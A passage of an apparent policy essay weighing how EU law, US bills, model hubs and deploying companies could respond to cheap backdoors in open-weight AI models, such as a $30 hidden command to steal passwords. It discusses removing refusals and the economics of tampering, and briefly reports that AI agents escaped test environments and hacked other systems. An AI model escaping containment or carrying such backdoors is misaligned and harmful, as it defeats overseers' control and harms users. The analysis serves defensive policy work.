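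### What EU law asks of people who modify models

The EU's AI Act puts obligations on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that trained it. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic sums that processors do, and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its provider must test it, including by attacking it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the ordinary obligations, but not from these extra duties.

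Somebody who modifies a model can also become a provider, but only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If nobody outside the company that trained the original knows that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

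A $30 backdoor uses far less compute than the threshold. At the prices and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume, a dollar buys about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, so $30 buys 9 × 10¹⁸. The lowest possible threshold is about 3,700 times as high and would cost around $110,000 to reach. For a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, reaching the threshold would cost at least $11 million. Having an AI agent edit weights directly involves no training, and neither does rewriting a chat template.

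*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that regulators judge case by case whether a change is significant, and that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. A regulator might still argue that a hidden command to steal passwords is a significant change, however little it cost to make. But the main duty of someone who modifies a model is to document the change, which a criminal won't do.

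The high threshold makes more sense for honest people. If every fine-tune made its author a provider, and the paperwork took four hours, a hobbyist who paid $30 for computing would spend another $200 worth of time on it. Attackers would ignore the rule, so nearly all of this burden would fall on honest people.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI were likely to come first, because both companies' AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can identify those companies, but it can't collect a fine from an attacker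 it can't identify. If it could, a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying €15 million would add €15,000 to the imaginary attacker's expected penalty, enough to make the business unprofitable.

### US federal policy and three bills

The US federal government has mostly not restricted open weights. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on their benefits and risks. The department's telecommunications agency published the report in July 2024 and advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for now. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged companies to release open models. None of these policies addresses modifying a model for $30, although using a backdoor to break into other people's computers is a crime under older laws.

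By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. A closed model's owner can switch it off at any time, but the government would have to block an open model before its release, because a later order would leave existing copies in use.

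Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act fits open models best in this respect, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. It could also burden them most, since a company that can't promise to withdraw a model may have to provide more evidence before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on open releases would depend largely on how the new regulator used its power to block them.

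The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. A developer could then face claims over a model that someone else had backdoored. The victim may know only that a program based on gpt-oss-120b stole a password, and OpenAI would want to prove that the program's model file was not the one it published. With a signed list of hashes, it could do so in minutes, provided the victim still had the file.

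The three bills probably wouldn't cover the backdoor, because they focus on companies that build advanced models. An evaluation of dangerous abilities wouldn't find the backdoor, because Mada's altered models repaired code as well as before. US law would also apply to only some of the original models, since three of Mada's five came from China and Canada.

### The case for openness and the cases for limits

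Kapoor's group argue that open weights let more people decide how AI should behave, help science, encourage competition and allow outsiders to inspect a model. Several of them worked for companies that publish or host open models, but research on backdoors supports their point about inspection. Khilar's method and Microsoft's scanner both need the model's files, so a customer who can only send questions to a closed model can't use them to check whether its developer built in a bias.

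The low price of tampering also benefits honest users, who can adapt a model just as cheaply. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that renting the processors to train the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million. A hospital that wants a model to read its own records can instead adapt a free one for the price of a dinner, without sending the records to anyone. It would be hard to make adaptation expensive for Mada's imitators while keeping it cheap for the hospital.

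Researchers can learn little about where a bias came from if they have a model's weights but not its training data, as Kapoor's group point out. Open models can reduce society's dependence on a few systems, but developers build most fine-tuned models on a few dozen base models, so a flaw in one of those would still spread widely.

Casper and colleagues support open research but stress that nobody can recall a released model or monitor its use, and that long supply chains let a single person add a backdoor. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, went further, telling a conference in November that anyone can now get frontier capability without guardrails, "regardless of intent". His company sells protection against attackers, so he has a reason to sound alarmed, but GLM-5.3's results partly support his claim.

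Developers cannot take back an open release, which is a good reason to be careful with a model that has a new and dangerous ability, but a weaker reason to stop releases because of backdoors. Even if every developer stopped releasing models today, attackers could still alter the millions already online. Demand for those models would fall as they aged, but that could take years, and users would get no new official versions in the meantime.

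Others would rather regulate distribution. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everybody through Hugging Face is different. Tse and colleagues describe hubs and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control once the weights are released. Z.AI would benefit from this view, since it moves part of the burden from developers to hubs.

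Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, disagrees. He says removing refusals just turns a model into "an answering machine", and he regards the safeguards as censorship. Andrew Arditi, whose research made the technique possible, told Stokel-Walker he feels torn.

The cost evidence supports Woodward on backdoors. For an attacker who spends $2,000 on labour and $30 on computing, free computing would lower the break-even value by only about 1.5%, while halving the downloads would double it. A rule that makes it harder to reach users therefore raises the break-even value far more than one that makes it harder to alter weights. Such a rule works less well against an attacker who needs only one copy in one company, and attackers could move to smaller hubs. Weidmann's objection matters too, because a rule against backdoors doesn't have to ban uncensored models. A hub can check who published a file and what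 is attached to it without judging what the model will discuss.

### Honest developers and anonymous uploaders

| Measure | Burden on honest developers | Effect on an anonymous uploader | Does it cover a $30 backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Less than 1% of training computing, plus some lost knowledge | None | No |
| Worst-case testing before release | More than $1 million if done as OpenAI imagined | None | No; every model would fail |
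| EU duties for providers | Documentation; evaluations and incident reports for the largest models | None | No; about 3,700 times too small |
| Approval before release | Delay, and perhaps a refusal | None while older models remain online | Probably not |
| Liability for unintended harm | Damages, or the cost of proving that somebody else altered the file | None without a name | Perhaps, but the original developer might get the bill |
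| Official compressed copies | About $2 per file | Fewer downloads | Indirectly |
| Duties for hubs | Some delay, and less anonymity for publishers | Higher costs and fewer downloads | Yes, if the hub is in reach of the law |
| Duties for companies that deploy models | Records of where each model came from | Smaller gains | Yes, once a company runs the file |

The first five measures apply to people who identify themselves, so a government that adopted all five would barely change what a backdoor costs an attacker or how much it earns. The measures may still be worth having, since a model that helps a novice make a weapon could do more damage than any password thief.

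Duties for hubs need careful wording. A law could require a large hub to read chat templates, reject files with data attached after the weights, answer reports within a day and tell users when a file they downloaded turns out to be malicious. Hugging Face could do all of this with existing methods. A law that instead made a hub liable for every backdoor it missed would push it to delete anything a scanner flagged. That could include tens of thousands of harmless models, many from hobbyists who could not easily prove their models were safe.

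Governments could ask companies that deploy someone else's model, in a public chatbot for example, to record the file's hash and where it came from, which takes a minute or two. If somebody later found a backdoor in that file, the company would know at once that it had exposed its customers, and investigators could trace other companies that had used the same copy.
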